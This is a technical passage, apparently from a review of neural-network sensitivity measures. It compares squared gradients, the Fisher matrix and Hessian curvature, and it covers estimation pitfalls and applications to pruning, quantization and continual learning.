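For an imperfect match, Thomas and colleagues bound the squared differences between the matrices H, F and C by constants times the χ² divergence. This divergence is the sum of (q − p)²/p over the labels, where q is the true probability and p the predicted one. Dividing by p makes the divergence very sensitive to labels whose predicted probability is wrongly close to zero. Suppose there are two labels, and one has a true probability of 0.01 but a predicted probability of 0.0001. The χ² divergence is then 0.98,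 although the average loss is only 0.036 above its lowest possible value. A low loss is therefore weak evidence that I(w) is close to the curvature.

One argument for C does not need the matching condition. If we treat the probability p as the network's output and −ln p as the loss, the Gauss–Newton part of the curvature is exactly g², so C is formally a Gauss–Newton matrix. Kunstner and colleagues accept the algebra but reject the conclusion that C can therefore stand in for curvature. The term that the usual split leaves out vanishes when the network fits perfectly, but the term left out here, −(1/p) ∂²p/∂w², need not. At a perfect fit g² is zero, so the omitted term is all of the curvature.

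Kunstner and colleagues recommend a simpler way to avoid the matching condition. Drawing one label per input from the network's own predictions and squaring the gradients for those labels gives an unbiased estimate of the diagonal of F, with about the same amount of computation. This estimate is not I(w), which is defined using the actual labels.

### What F measures away from a minimum

F also has a meaning that doesn't depend on real labels or on how well the network fits them. The KL divergence measures how far the disturbed network's output probabilities lie from the original's. For one input it is

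KL = E_model[ln p_w(y|x) − ln p_{w+δ}(y|x)]

where the labels come from the original network. This is the average rise in the loss that the perturbation δ would cause if the original network's predictions were exactly right. Expanding it in powers of δ gives a slope term and a curvature term. The slope term is zero, because slopes average to zero over the model's own labels. By the Fisher identity, the curvature term contains F. Averaged over inputs,

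KL ≈ ½ δᵀFδ

and the omitted terms shrink with the cube of the perturbation or faster. Martens adds that exchanging the roles of the original and disturbed networks changes only those smaller terms.

In the one-weight model, raising w by 0.1 changes p from 0.700 to 0.721. The exact KL divergence is 0.00104, and the formula gives ½ × 0.21 × 0.01 = 0.00105. Suppose every label is 1, so the model is far from a minimum. The same change lowers the average loss by 0.029 because it moves the prediction closer to the labels. The KL divergence is still 0.00104 because it depends only on the predictions before and after the change.

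F is therefore a natural measure for an engineer who wants a chip to reproduce the software network's predictions, including its mistakes. Unlike I(w), F also reflects shifts in probability between wrong labels.

### From I(w) to predicted damage

We can now connect the rise in average loss to the expected squared gradient. For a network with weights w and a perturbation δ,

L(w + δ) − L(w) ≈ ½ δᵀHδ ≈ ½ δᵀFδ ≈ ½ δᵀCδ ≈ ½ Σᵢ I(wᵢ) δᵢ²

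The predicted increase in loss is half the sum, over all weights, of the expected squared gradient I(wᵢ) times the squared change in the weight. If the changes are independent noise with mean zero and variance sᵢ², the predicted increase averages ½ Σᵢ sᵢ² I(wᵢ), which is half the expected squared change in the loss on a single example. If the weights are rounded to values spaced d apart, the usual estimate of the rounding error's variance is d²/12, so the predicted increase is Σᵢ I(wᵢ) d²/24.

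The predicted damage from deleting a single weight wᵢ is ½ I(wᵢ)wᵢ². *Fishers for Free?* gives this score with Fᵢᵢ in place of I(wᵢ). This score is the saliency from Optimal Brain Damage, with squared gradients in place of second derivatives.

Nguyen, Hofstee and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-Form Fisher-Guided Compression-Rate Allocation for Large Language Models*, use a version of this chain to decide how much to compress each layer of a network. They compute mean squared gradients from 128 passages of text, treat them as an estimate of F and then of H, and ignore interactions between layers. The resulting formula is half a weighted sum of squared weight changes, plus a remainder that shrinks with the cube of the change.

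The chain has accumulated four assumptions:

- The loss is a negative log-likelihood, in natural logarithms. Without this, the Fisher identity gives no reason for squared slopes and curvature to be related.

- The network fits the data well. This covers several requirements. The average slopes must be zero, so that the slope term drops out. The residuals must be small or cancel, so that H is close to F. The predicted probabilities must match the real ones, so that F is close to C.

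- The change in the weights is small. In the one-weight model, the formula predicts a rise of 0.42 in the loss for a change of 2 in either direction. The actual rise is 0.30 when the weight increases and 0.47 when it decreases.

- The changes in different weights do not interact. Independent noise satisfies this on average, and so does a change to a single weight. Rounding and pruning many weights at once may not.

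Researchers often state the second assumption as a brief condition on training. *SVD-Surgeon* (2026), a method for compressing language models, takes each layer's Hessian to be well approximated by C "near convergence". Convergence makes the average slopes small, but it doesn't guarantee that the predicted probabilities are right, and Kunstner and colleagues identify this reading of "good fit" as a common misunderstanding. By contrast, *Less is MoE* (2026), which uses mean squared gradients to choose which parts of a language model to remove, warns that these gradients can give a noticeably biased estimate of both F and H when the model is already trained and the text comes from a separate calibration set.

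*Scalable Kronecker-Fisher Approximation* (2026) also gives direct evidence against ignoring interactions between weights. It found off-diagonal structure in the Hessians of four language models with 350 million to 7 billion weights. Interactions matter most for rounding methods that adjust some weights to compensate for errors in others, because these methods make the errors dependent by design.

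These approximations can err in either direction. Nguyen and colleagues present their formula as an upper bound on the damage but acknowledge that it is only an estimate, because leaving out the interactions between layers can lower the prediction as well as raise it.

Choosing which weights to protect requires only a correct ranking of the weights, which is easier to get than an accurate prediction of the loss. If I(w) is ten times smaller than the curvature for every weight, the predicted damage is ten times too small, but the ranking is still correct. An engineer with a fixed number of precise memory cells can therefore assign them without knowing this factor. The factor is needed to set a tolerance for the total loss or to compare two networks, since it may differ between them.

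## When do squared gradients and curvature disagree?

The squared gradient and the curvature disagree when a network's predicted probabilities don't match the labels. In a network that fits its data almost perfectly, the squared gradient I(w) can be a hundred times smaller than the curvature, while in an overconfident network it can be several times larger. At some minima the curvature itself is zero, and then neither quantity predicts the damage from perturbing the weights.

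### Estimating a mean

Thomas and colleagues give an example with one weight, θ, the model's estimate of the mean of some numbers x. The loss is ½(x − θ)², so the slope is θ − x and the curvature is 1 for every x. At the minimum, θ equals the mean of the data, so C, the average squared slope, equals the variance of the data. H and F are both 1 whatever the data.

Suppose the numbers are people's heights, with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres. C is 100 if the heights are in centimetres and 0.01 if they are in metres. H is 1 in both cases, and an error of δ in θ raises the average loss by exactly ½δ². Measuring more people doesn't remove the mismatch, because it only brings C closer to the variance. C and H differ because this loss corresponds to a Gaussian with variance 1, and the heights have a different variance. Dividing the loss by the true variance would make H, F and C equal again.

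Their other example is a linear model with several outputs, whose targets contain random noise. If the noise has the same variance σ² in every output, then C is σ² times H at the best weights, so I(w) ranks the weights correctly and is wrong only by a constant factor. But if the noise variance is 1 in one output and 0.01 in another, a weight leading to the noisier output has an I(w) 100 times larger than a weight of equal curvature leading to the other, so the ranking partly reflects how noisy the targets are.

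### Overconfident and underconfident predictions

In the logistic model with one weight, which predicts label 1 with probability p, the curvature is p(1 − p). If a fraction q of the labels are 1, the mean squared slope is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p². Subtracting the curvature gives

I(w) − H = (2p − 1)(p − q)

For p above 0.5, I(w) is higher than the curvature if the model is overconfident (p > q) and lower if it is underconfident (p < q). At p = 0.5, I(w) equals the curvature regardless of the labels.

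| Predicted probability of label 1 | Share of labels that are 1 | I(w) | Curvature | I(w) ÷ curvature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 70% | 0.21 | 0.21 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 100% | 0.0001 | 0.0099 | 0.01 |
| 0.99 | 90% | 0.098 | 0.0099 | 9.9 |
| 0.9 | 50% | 0.41 | 0.09 | 4.6 |

When every label is 1 and the prediction p is 0.99, I(w) understates the curvature about a hundredfold. Noise of standard deviation 0.1 would raise the average loss by about 0.00005, but the formula with I(w) gives 0.0000005. The discrepancy grows as the fit improves, because the curvature shrinks in proportion to 1 − p and I(w) shrinks in proportion to (1 − p)². At p = 0.999, the curvature is about a thousand times I(w).

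Now suppose someone tests the same model on new data, where only 90% of the labels are 1. The weight and the curvature stay the same, but I(w) rises from a hundredth of the curvature to ten times the curvature. I(w) can thus depend as much on the examples as on the network.

With evenly split labels and a prediction of 0.9, the model is far from its minimum. The mean slope is 0.4, and its square accounts for 0.16 of the expected squared slope of 0.41. The other 0.25 is the variance of the slope, which alone is almost three times the curvature. Subtracting the mean gradient before squaring would therefore not make the two measures agree.

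Curvature can also be misleading when the fit is nearly perfect. *A simple connection from loss flatness to compressed neural representations* (2023) cites Granziol's finding that networks with large weights and a low classification loss can have a very small Hessian trace and still do badly on new data. In the one-weight model, doubling w from 4.6 to 9.2 raises p from 0.99 to 0.9999 and reduces the curvature a hundredfold, but the model makes the same decisions.

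### Why more examples do not help

Kunstner and colleagues argue that C, despite the name "empirical Fisher", does not estimate F from a sample, because the labels in a dataset don't come from the network's own predictions. In the example with evenly split labels, a million real labels give a mean squared slope of 0.41, while a million labels drawn from the model's predictions would give 0.09.

Kunstner and colleagues point out that many statisticians use "empirical Fisher" to mean F itself, computed on a sample of inputs with labels still averaged over the model's predictions. A theorem about the "empirical Fisher" in a statistics paper may therefore not apply to squared gradients computed with real labels.

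Kunstner and colleagues also argue that machine-learning models are unlikely to meet both of their conditions for C to approximate F. The first condition is that the model can reproduce the true label probabilities. This is plausible for a scientific model whose equations come from knowledge of the subject, but a simple classifier is usually only a rough description of its data. They demonstrate this with logistic regression, which they say assumes that the inputs in each class have the same spread. C approximated F well at the minimum when the data satisfied this assumption, but could be arbitrarily wrong when the data violated it, even with many examples. The classifiers were at least 85% accurate on the data that violated the assumption and 73% accurate on the data that satisfied it, so high accuracy does not show that C is close to F.

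A deep network can represent almost any probabilities, so it meets the first condition, but the same flexibility makes the second, having enough data, harder to meet. Deep networks usually have so many weights relative to their data that they can fit the training labels almost perfectly, which drives C, but generally not H, towards zero.

Kunstner and colleagues accept that methods based on C often work, but suggest that they do so by adapting to noise in the gradients rather than to curvature. They leave open that C may be a good approximation for some kinds of model. In their training experiments, C worked well as a substitute for F on one classification dataset, but in a regression on Boston house prices, steps based on C sometimes pointed in almost the opposite direction to steps based on F. Comparing these steps is a harsher test than ranking weights by the diagonal, because the steps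 use the inverse of each matrix, which magnifies errors in directions of low curvature.

Some recent papers still justify C in the way that Kunstner and colleagues criticise. *Complete-SVD* (2026), a method for compressing language models, derives C from F by assigning all the probability to the correct label, on the grounds that this label matters most for the loss. But the wrong label can matter more for F. If the one-weight model gives the correct label a probability of 0.99, that label contributes 0.99 × 0.01² ≈ 0.0001 to F. The wrong label has a slope 99 times steeper and contributes 0.01 × 0.99² ≈ 0.0098, so the approximation discards 99% of F.

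*Fishers for Free?* acknowledges the objections to C but notes that it is still popular for measuring how important each parameter is. This use is easier to defend because it needs only the relative sizes of C's entries.

### Exact comparisons in small networks

Thomas and colleagues measured how far H, F and C differ in trained networks. They trained five architectures (logistic regression, fully connected networks with one and two hidden layers, and two small convolutional networks) on three standard image datasets, MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN. They also varied the learning rate, the batch size and the number of training images. They converted every image to greyscale and shrank it to 7 × 7 pixels, which kept the networks small enough that they could compute all three matrices exactly. With 70 hidden units, for example, the network with one hidden layer has about 4,200 weights, so H has about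 18 million entries.

They compared the scale of two matrices by the ratio of their traces, and the direction by the cosine between them. To compute the cosine, they treated each matrix as one long list of numbers. The cosine equals 1 if one matrix is a positive multiple of the other. At the start of training, H pointed in a different direction from F and C, but the cosines between all three matrices soon became very high. F and H also had nearly the same trace, while the trace of C was larger.

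We would expect overconfident predictions to produce a larger C, but a network that fits its training images almost perfectly should have a smaller C. The direction of the discrepancy is hard to interpret because the paper doesn't state whether this comparison used training or test images. In a separate measurement on training images, F and C eventually coincided for some models, but they could still differ widely when the training loss was low.

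The high cosines are good evidence that C identifies the most sensitive parts of a small network, but much weaker evidence about the rest of the network, because the largest entries dominate a cosine. For example, if three weights have curvatures of 100, 2 and 1 and squared gradients of 100, 1 and 2, the cosine between the two lists is 0.9999, even though they rank the second and third weights in opposite orders.

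*Rethinking Bregman Divergences in Kronecker-Factored Optimizers* (Liu, Zhou and Zhao, 2026) examines the large and small directions separately. It uses a two-layer transformer trained to classify the sentiment of 1,000 sentences. For three weight matrices in the second layer, it compares the main directions of H with those of a matrix built from gradients. A score of 1 means that two sets of directions span the same space. The top five directions scored between 0.75 and 0.90, but directions 180 to 200 scored only about 0.1. If each weight matrix has 64 × 64 entries, as the size of the network suggests, random directions would score about 0.07.

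Some of this drop may come from how they estimated the matrix. They used 200 gradients, which can span at most 200 directions, so directions 180 to 200 are the least reliable in the sample. Each gradient was also an average over a batch of sentences, whereas C is defined using gradients for single examples. The result is still consistent with the high cosines in Thomas and colleagues, since a cosine could be high even if the smaller directions agree poorly.

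### Evidence from larger models

Comparisons of C with H are much harder in large models. *Cross-Modal Latent Influence* (2026) tried several curvature matrices for tracing a model's behaviour back to individual training examples. The model processes images and text and has about 600 million parameters. H had strongly negative as well as positive curvatures, so the loss fell in some directions away from the trained weights. C can't represent negative curvature, because an average of squares is never negative.

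*On the Curvature of the Loss Landscape* (Pouplin, Roy and colleagues, 2023) notes that positive and negative curvatures can cancel, so the trace of the Hessian can be zero at a point that is not flat. With curvatures of 5 and −5, for example, independent noise in the weights leaves the expected loss unchanged to second order, as a trace of zero predicts, though a single draw can still raise or lower the loss considerably. The trace of C is positive unless every gradient is zero, so it would wrongly predict that the loss rises on average.

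*Cross-Modal Latent Influence* estimated C from only 32 examples, which cover at most 32 of the 600 million directions. Applying the inverse of this matrix to a gradient left the gradient's direction almost unchanged, with an alignment score of 0.987. The calculation was stable mainly because a constant added to the diagonal dominated nearly every direction, so its stability is not evidence that C matched the curvature. The diagonal of C is less affected by this limit, since even 32 examples give a noisy estimate for every weight.

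*Less is MoE* ranked parts of a 14-billion-parameter language model by squared gradients and compared this ranking with rankings by absolute gradients and by weight size. Comparing it with a ranking by the diagonal of H would have answered the question more directly, but the paper leaves this to future work because a faithful estimate of the diagonal would take several times as much computation as the squared gradients. The good agreement in networks with a few thousand weights may therefore not extend to models with billions.

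### Rankings, predictions and comparisons between networks

If C were exactly α times H, I(w) would rank the weights correctly but misstate the rise in loss by the factor α. An engineer could find the correction factor by adding known noise to the weights, measuring the rise in average loss and dividing it by the predicted rise. The correction would apply only to that network and dataset.

Comparing two networks by the trace of C is risky because α depends on how well each one fits its data. Suppose network A has a Hessian trace of 10 and fits its data almost perfectly, with α = 0.01. Network B has a Hessian trace of 5 and fits less well, with α = 0.5. The traces of C are 0.1 and 2.5, so B appears 25 times as sensitive as A, although equal noise in all the weights would raise B's loss only half as much as A's. The difference between C and H can itself be informative, and Thomas and colleagues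 use it to estimate the generalisation gap through a formula called the Takeuchi information criterion.

Even within one network, α can vary from weight to weight, because different weights may matter for different inputs. Suppose one weight receives an activation of 10 on inputs where the network gives the correct label a probability of 0.99. Its curvature is 100 × 0.0099 = 0.99, and its squared gradient is 100 × 0.0001 = 0.01. Another weight receives an activation of 1 on ambiguous inputs, where the network predicts 0.6 and is right 60% of the time. Its curvature and squared gradient are both 0.24. If the two kinds of input are equally common, the same amount of noise raises the average loss about four times as much in the first weight as in the second, but I(w) is far higher for the second.

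I(w) is therefore most useful for finding a network's most sensitive weights, particularly when the network is similarly confident across inputs. It is less reliable for choosing between weights of similar sensitivity, or for identifying weights that are safe to store at low precision. A weight that matters only on inputs the network has learned very well may have a tiny I(w) and still need high precision.

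### When the curvature is zero

Suppose a network's output is w², its loss is half the squared error, and w = 0. The slope of the output is 2w = 0, so the gradient is zero on every example, and F and C are both zero. If the target is −0.5, the loss is ½(w² + 0.5)², whose curvature at w = 0 is 1. All this curvature comes from the residual, and I(w) does not measure it.

If the target is 0, the loss is ½w⁴ and the curvature is zero as well. Noise of standard deviation s raises the average loss by 1.5s⁴, which is 0.00015 for s = 0.1 and 0.094 for s = 0.5. For a weight with curvature 1, the same noise raises the average loss by 0.005 and 0.125. Small noise in a weight with no measured sensitivity can thus have almost no effect on the loss, while larger noise raises it nearly as much as it would for an ordinary weight. Other flat directions leave the loss unchanged at any distance, such as changes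 to a weight that feeds a unit with no effect on the output. Second derivatives at the trained weights are zero in both cases, so they cannot be used to tell them apart.

Singular learning theory, a branch of statistics developed by Sumio Watanabe, studies minima of this kind. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, apply it to neural networks, whose loss they say is not locally quadratic near its minima. They consider all the settings of the weights near a minimum whose loss is within a tolerance ε of the lowest value. As ε shrinks, the volume V of this region usually follows

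V(ε) ∝ ε^λ

and in some cases there is also a logarithmic factor. The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient. If the curvature is positive in every direction, λ is half the number of weights, however sharp the minimum is.

Lau and colleagues compare two losses with two weights each. For w₁² + w₂², λ is 1, so dividing the loss tolerance by 16 also divides the area of the low-loss region by 16. For w₁²w₂⁴, λ is ¼, so dividing the tolerance by 16 only halves the area. The Hessian of this second loss is zero at the origin, so it gives no information about how fast the region shrinks. *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) concludes that at such minima the coefficient λ, rather than the number of directions with nonzero curvature, measures how freely the parameters can change.

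Lau and colleagues estimate the coefficient by sampling many settings of the weights near the trained ones, favouring those with a low loss, and measuring how much higher their average loss is than the trained network's. The estimates were accurate in networks without nonlinear activations, for which theory gives the true values, at sizes of up to 100 million parameters. But the method produces one number for a whole network, so it can't replace I(w) for deciding which weights to protect.

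In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) tested whether the coefficient predicts how well language models tolerate changes to their weights. They used Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, at many stages of training. For each model and stage, they rounded the weights to a limited set of values and found the smallest number of values that kept the increase in loss to 0.5 or less. Models with a higher coefficient needed more values. Over selected ranges of training, the relationship was nearly a straight line, with an R² of at least 0.98 (1 would be a perfect fit).

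This evidence is weaker than it looks from the R². The coefficient and the required number of values both generally rose during training, and plotting the number of values against the training step gave similar curves. The theory also predicts a straight line for the number of bits, which is the logarithm of the number of values, but the reported fits use the number of values itself. The two relationships are hard to tell apart over a short range.

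Urdshals and colleagues also added random noise to the weights. When the noise was proportional to each weight's size, models with a higher coefficient mostly tolerated less of it, as the theory predicts. With equal noise on every weight, the relationship was "more complicated", probably because the size of the weights changed during training. They didn't compare the coefficient with H or C as a predictor, so it is still unclear how much of the damage in real language models comes from the higher-order terms that curvature and squared gradients leave out.

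## How is it estimated over inputs and perturbations?

Estimating I(w) takes one gradient computation per example. Small departures from the correct procedure can change the estimate a thousandfold, and they occur in some widely used code. The perturbation-averaged sensitivity also averages over randomly perturbed copies of the network, and it responds to curvature even where I(w) is zero.

### One backward pass per example

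The algorithm keeps a running total for every weight, starting at zero.

1. Run the network on one example and compute the loss.
2. Use backpropagation to get the slope of that loss along every weight.
3. Square each slope and add it to that weight's total.
4. After N examples, divide each total by N.

This takes N gradient computations. According to *Fishers for Free?*, researchers typically use a few hundred or a few thousand examples.

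The third step is awkward because training software processes many examples at once. For each layer, one matrix multiplication multiplies activations by slopes and adds up the products over the whole batch. *ZEMA* (2026), which describes a training algorithm that needs the spread of gradients across examples, points out that the individual gradients can't be recovered from this sum. Storing a separate gradient for each example would require 800 billion numbers for a batch of 100 examples and a model with 8 billion weights. Many researchers instead process one example at a time, which is slow because the examples no longer run in parallel.

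In a plain fully connected layer, each example's slope for a weight is the input activation a times the slope d at the receiving unit, so its square is a²d². Squaring the activations and the unit slopes before the usual matrix multiplication therefore gives the sum of squared slopes over examples, without computing each example's slope separately. This shortcut fails when one example uses the same weight several times, as when a language model applies it at every token, because the contributions from those uses must be added before squaring.

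### Squaring the average of a batch

Squaring G, the batch-average slope that standard software returns, gives too small a value, as noted earlier. Averaging B independently drawn examples leaves the mean slope at ḡ but divides the variance by B, so

E[G²] = ḡ² + Var[g(x)]/B

while I(w) = ḡ² + Var[g(x)]. At a minimum of the loss, ḡ is zero and E[G²] is I(w)/B. With the slopes 2, −1 and −1, for example, I(w) is 2, but squaring the averages of random pairs drawn with replacement gives 1. A batch containing each of the three examples once gives 0.

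*On Design Principles for Private Adaptive Optimizers* (2025) calls the two procedures "square-then-average" and "average-then-square". I(w) requires the first, and Adam uses the second.

Multiplying G² by B corrects the error only at a minimum of the loss. Elsewhere the result is Bḡ² + Var[g(x)], which overstates the contribution of the mean slope and can change the ranking of weights. Suppose one weight has a mean slope of 0 and a variance of 10, and another has a mean slope of 0.5 and a variance of 1. Their expected squared gradients are 10 and 1.25. Squaring the average gradient over batches of 100 gives expected values of 0.1 and 0.26, so the less sensitive weight ranks higher, and multiplying both by 100 doesn't change the order.

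*On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning* (van de Ven, 2025) reports that this error is common in software for continual learning, where a network learns a series of tasks. Elastic weight consolidation, a popular method, protects what the network has already learned by adding a penalty to the loss on each new task. The penalty is (λ/2) Σᵢ Fᵢᵢδᵢ², where δᵢ is the change in weight i since the previous task and λ sets the strength. Two well-known libraries, Avalanche and PyCIL, compute Fᵢᵢ by squaring batch gradients.

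With batches of 128 images, van de Ven had to make λ orders of magnitude larger than with the exact F. We would expect this if averaging the gradients in each batch made the entries about 128 times too small, but the printed formula sums the gradients, which would make the entries too large. When λ was tuned separately for each method, squaring batch gradients worked about as well as squaring single gradients. A wrong scale therefore does little harm when λ is tuned by experiment, but it would make a prediction of how much the loss will rise badly wrong.

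Random signs allow the use of whole batches without this error. The method multiplies each example's loss by +1 or −1 at random, adds up the results, and runs backpropagation once. The square of the resulting slope contains g(x)² for every example plus cross terms between examples, which average to zero because of the random signs. Dividing this square by B gives an unbiased estimate of I(w), whether or not the network is at a minimum.

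The estimate is noisy. In a large batch, the signed sum is roughly Gaussian, and the square of a zero-mean Gaussian variable has a standard deviation of √2 times its mean, so it takes about 200 batches to bring the typical error down to 10%. *Deterministic Bounds and Random Estimates of Metric Tensors on Neuromanifolds* (Sun, 2025) gives an unbiased random estimator for F that also takes one backward pass per batch.

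### Averaging over tokens

The same problem occurs within a single text. A language model's loss on a text is usually the average of its losses on T tokens, so squaring the gradient of that loss squares the average of the per-token gradients.

For text that the model itself generates, *Understanding LLM Parameter Update Sparsity through the Lens of Fisher* (2026) proves a simple relation between the two. Given the preceding text, the slope of the next token's loss averages to zero over the model's predictions. The slopes for earlier tokens are already fixed by then, so their products with the new slope also average to zero. All the cross terms disappear, which leaves

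E[(g₁ + … + g_T)²] = E[g₁²] + … + E[g_T²]

If the mean squared gradient per token is v, then for a text of T tokens the mean squared gradient is Tv for the summed loss and v/T for the averaged loss. With 1,000 tokens, these are 1,000v and 0.001v, a millionfold difference caused only by whether the software sums or averages the loss.

This is not guaranteed for text written by people, where the cross terms measure correlations between token predictions, as *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) notes. If the slopes average to zero and any two in a text have a correlation of ρ, the expected squared slope of the averaged loss is v(1 + (T − 1)ρ)/T. With 1,000 tokens and a correlation of 0.01, this is about 0.011v, so multiplying by T to correct for the averaging would give about 11v instead of v.

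Averaging over tokens also gives texts of different lengths unequal influence. *Learning to Adapt Cross-Domain Preferences via Meta-LoRA for LLM Personalization* (2026) squares gradients of token-averaged losses to decide which parameters to protect while adapting a model to a user. If the per-token gradients are uncorrelated with mean zero, a 500-token interaction contributes a tenth as much as a 50-token one. Parameters that matter mainly in long interactions then get less protection than their per-token sensitivity justifies.

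A separate backward pass for every token avoids all this but takes T times as many passes. In *How Far Does Second-Order Linear Response Predict Quantization Mismatch?*, Lu and Ni (2026) instead generate 256 tokens from the model, add up their log-probabilities, and run one backward pass for the whole sequence. The squared gradients estimate F per sequence, and dividing them by 256 gives the value per token.

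Averaging gradients over both the sequences in a batch and their tokens can make the squared gradient much smaller. *Ember* (2026) derives the mean squared gradient for a batch of M token positions and shows that, when the mean gradient is zero, it is proportional to 1/M. The Pythia language models were trained on batches of about two million tokens, so at a minimum of the loss, their mean squared batch gradient could be about two million times smaller than the per-token value. The derivation treats positions as independent, which *Ember* acknowledges is only an approximation for text.

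### Which labels to use

I(w) uses the data labels. For F, we can either draw one label per input from the model or compute the squared slope for every possible label and weight each by its predicted probability. The weighted sum is exact for each input but needs one backward pass per class. That takes little compute with two classes but is impractical for a language model with 100,000 possible next tokens.

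van de Ven compared these choices using elastic weight consolidation on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, split into five tasks with two classes each. The table gives the average accuracy over 30 runs, and the training time added to the 627 seconds needed without a penalty.

| How the squared slopes were computed | Quantity estimated | Accuracy | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum over both classes, all images | F | 84.9% | 345 s |
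| Sum over both classes, 500 images | F | 84.6% | 41 s |
| One label drawn from the model, all images | F | 83.8% | 190 s |
| Data labels, all images | C | 83.3% | 190 s |
| Data labels, squared batch gradients | Neither | 83.4% | 40 s |
| No penalty | None | 69.5% | 0 s |

Using any of the estimates gives far higher accuracy than using no penalty. The differences between the estimates are less certain, because each accuracy has a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points. Accuracy is 1.6 points higher with the exact sum than with the data labels, which is about 1.6 standard errors of the difference if we treat the runs as independent. On easier tasks with handwritten digits, every estimate gave about 99%. Van de Ven recommends computing F exactly on fewer images when time is short, which is good advice for problems with few classes.

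Drawing labels from the model also removes the need for random signs. The gradient on each input then averages to zero over the labels, so the cross terms between examples average to zero too. Multiplying the squared batch gradient by B therefore gives an unbiased estimate of F, even far from a minimum. *Fishers for Free?* credits this result to Lin and colleagues and notes that it doesn't hold for data labels.

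### How many examples are enough?

An estimate of F varies because we have a limited sample of inputs and because we draw labels at random. Soen and Sun (2024), in *Trade-Offs of Diagonal Fisher Information Matrix Estimators*, separate these two sources of error. Write F(x) for a weight's entry in F on input x alone. With n inputs and m labels drawn for each, the variance of the estimate is

(1/n) Var[F(x)] + (1/nm) E[V(x)]

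where V(x) is the variance of the squared slope on input x over labels drawn from the model. More labels per input reduce only the second term, and an exact sum over classes removes it. More inputs reduce both.

For squared-error loss, V(x) is 2F(x)², so estimating F(x) from one sampled label gives a typical error of 141%. Sampling is unnecessary in this case, because F(x) is the sum of the squared slopes of the outputs.

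For classification, the error of the estimate depends on how confident the network is. In the logistic model with one weight, which predicts label 1 with probability p, the variance of the squared slope divided by its squared mean is (1 − 2p)²/(p(1 − p)). Reducing the typical error to 10% therefore takes 76 sampled labels if p is 0.7 and about 9,700 if p is 0.99. At 0.99, nearly all of F comes from label 0, which is drawn about once in a hundred times.

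As predictions approach certainty, the label term shrinks in absolute terms, consistent with Soen and Sun's expectation that it disappears. However, F also shrinks, and in this model the relative error grows.

A second estimator averages the second derivative of the loss over sampled labels. In the last layer of a classifier, this derivative is a²p(1 − p), where a is the activation that the weight multiplies and p is the predicted probability of the class the weight leads to. It doesn't depend on the label, so it has no label noise and is easy to compute exactly. In a four-layer digit classifier with smooth activations, squared slopes had lower variance than second derivatives in the first three layers, but their variance was highest in the last layer. An engineer could therefore use the exact formula for the last layer and squared slopes for the others.

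Estimating I(w) requires no sampled labels, but the estimate depends on which inputs are sampled. In the earlier example, a weight has a slope of 10 on 1% of inputs and 0 on the rest. A sample of 100 inputs has a 37% chance of containing none of that 1%, which would make the estimate 0 instead of 1. Reducing the typical error to 10% takes about 9,900 inputs. Lu and Ni found that a few sequences can also dominate the average in language models, and that low-precision arithmetic can badly distort individual gradients.

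### Reusing the averages that Adam stores

Adam keeps a number v for each weight and updates it at every training step:

v ← βv + (1 − β)G²

G is the gradient averaged over the batch, and β is usually 0.999. *Fishers for Free?* tested whether v can replace the diagonal of C. v squares the gradient after averaging it over the batch, and it also mixes gradients from different stages of training, when the weights had other values. With β = 0.999, v mostly reflects about the last 1,000 steps, though the paper gives 10,000.

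The researchers ran six comparisons, including pruning an image classifier, merging several fine-tuned language models into one, and continual learning. In each, they compared v with squared gradients computed on data labels and with a method that used neither. Results with v were slightly worse for pruning, considerably better for one kind of merging, and similar in the other comparisons. They attribute the improvement in merging to that task's instability. Computing the squared gradients took between 2.5 seconds and 14 hours, while loading v took less than a second.

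Only continual learning depended on the scale of v. On ten tasks made from the image dataset CIFAR-100, accuracy was 76.0% with the computed squared gradients, 75.3% with v after rescaling, and 61.5% with v as stored. The researchers found by experiment that the best scaling factor was the number of examples in the dataset, but they had no derivation for it.

These experiments show that v is good enough for several tasks that use relative sensitivities. They don't compare its entries with I(w) directly, so v is a reasonable first guess at which weights are sensitive but a poor basis for predicting a rise in loss. Developers also seldom publish v with their models. Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, had to estimate it for the Pythia models from fresh samples of training data.

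### Estimating curvature directly

Hutchinson's method, described earlier, uses random vectors to estimate the trace or diagonal of H without assuming that squared gradients match curvature. *Catastrophic Fisher Explosion* (2020) used 30 random vectors to estimate the trace, and computed the gradient only once because every product with H can reuse it.

Estimates of single diagonal entries are much noisier than estimates of the trace. If the entries of the random vector are +1 or −1, the estimate of Hᵢᵢ from one draw has a variance of Σ Hᵢⱼ² over the other weights j. For a weight with curvature 1 that interacts with 10,000 others at a strength of 0.05, the variance is 25, so it takes 2,500 draws to bring the typical error down to 10%. Estimates of squared gradients don't have this noise from interactions between weights.

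Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?*, also measure curvature without derivatives. They add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ|wᵢ| to each weight, measure the average rise in loss, and divide it by σ². As σ shrinks, the result approaches half the trace of the Hessian with each diagonal entry Hᵢᵢ multiplied by wᵢ². At larger σ, it also includes higher-order terms. The method gives only one number for the whole network.

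### Averaging over disturbed copies

The perturbation-averaged sensitivity combines noise with squared gradients, so it gives a value for every weight. Borders and colleagues define it by replacing the trained weights with a disturbed version and averaging over the disturbances as well as the inputs. If each disturbance adds a random vector δ to the weights W, the definition is

I_pert(w) = ⟨ (∂ℓ(x; W + δ)/∂w)² ⟩ over x and δ

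To see what the extra average adds, consider the gradient of the average loss first. Suppose this loss is exactly quadratic and the trained weights are at its minimum. At the disturbed weights, the slope along weight i is Σⱼ Hᵢⱼδⱼ. If the δⱼ are independent, with mean zero and variance s², the cross terms in the square average to zero, which leaves

E[(Σⱼ Hᵢⱼδⱼ)²] = s² Σⱼ Hᵢⱼ² = s² (H²)ᵢᵢ

The last step holds because H is symmetric. For each weight, the mean squared slope of the average loss over the perturbed copies is therefore the noise variance times the corresponding diagonal entry of H², even though the slope at the unperturbed weights is zero.

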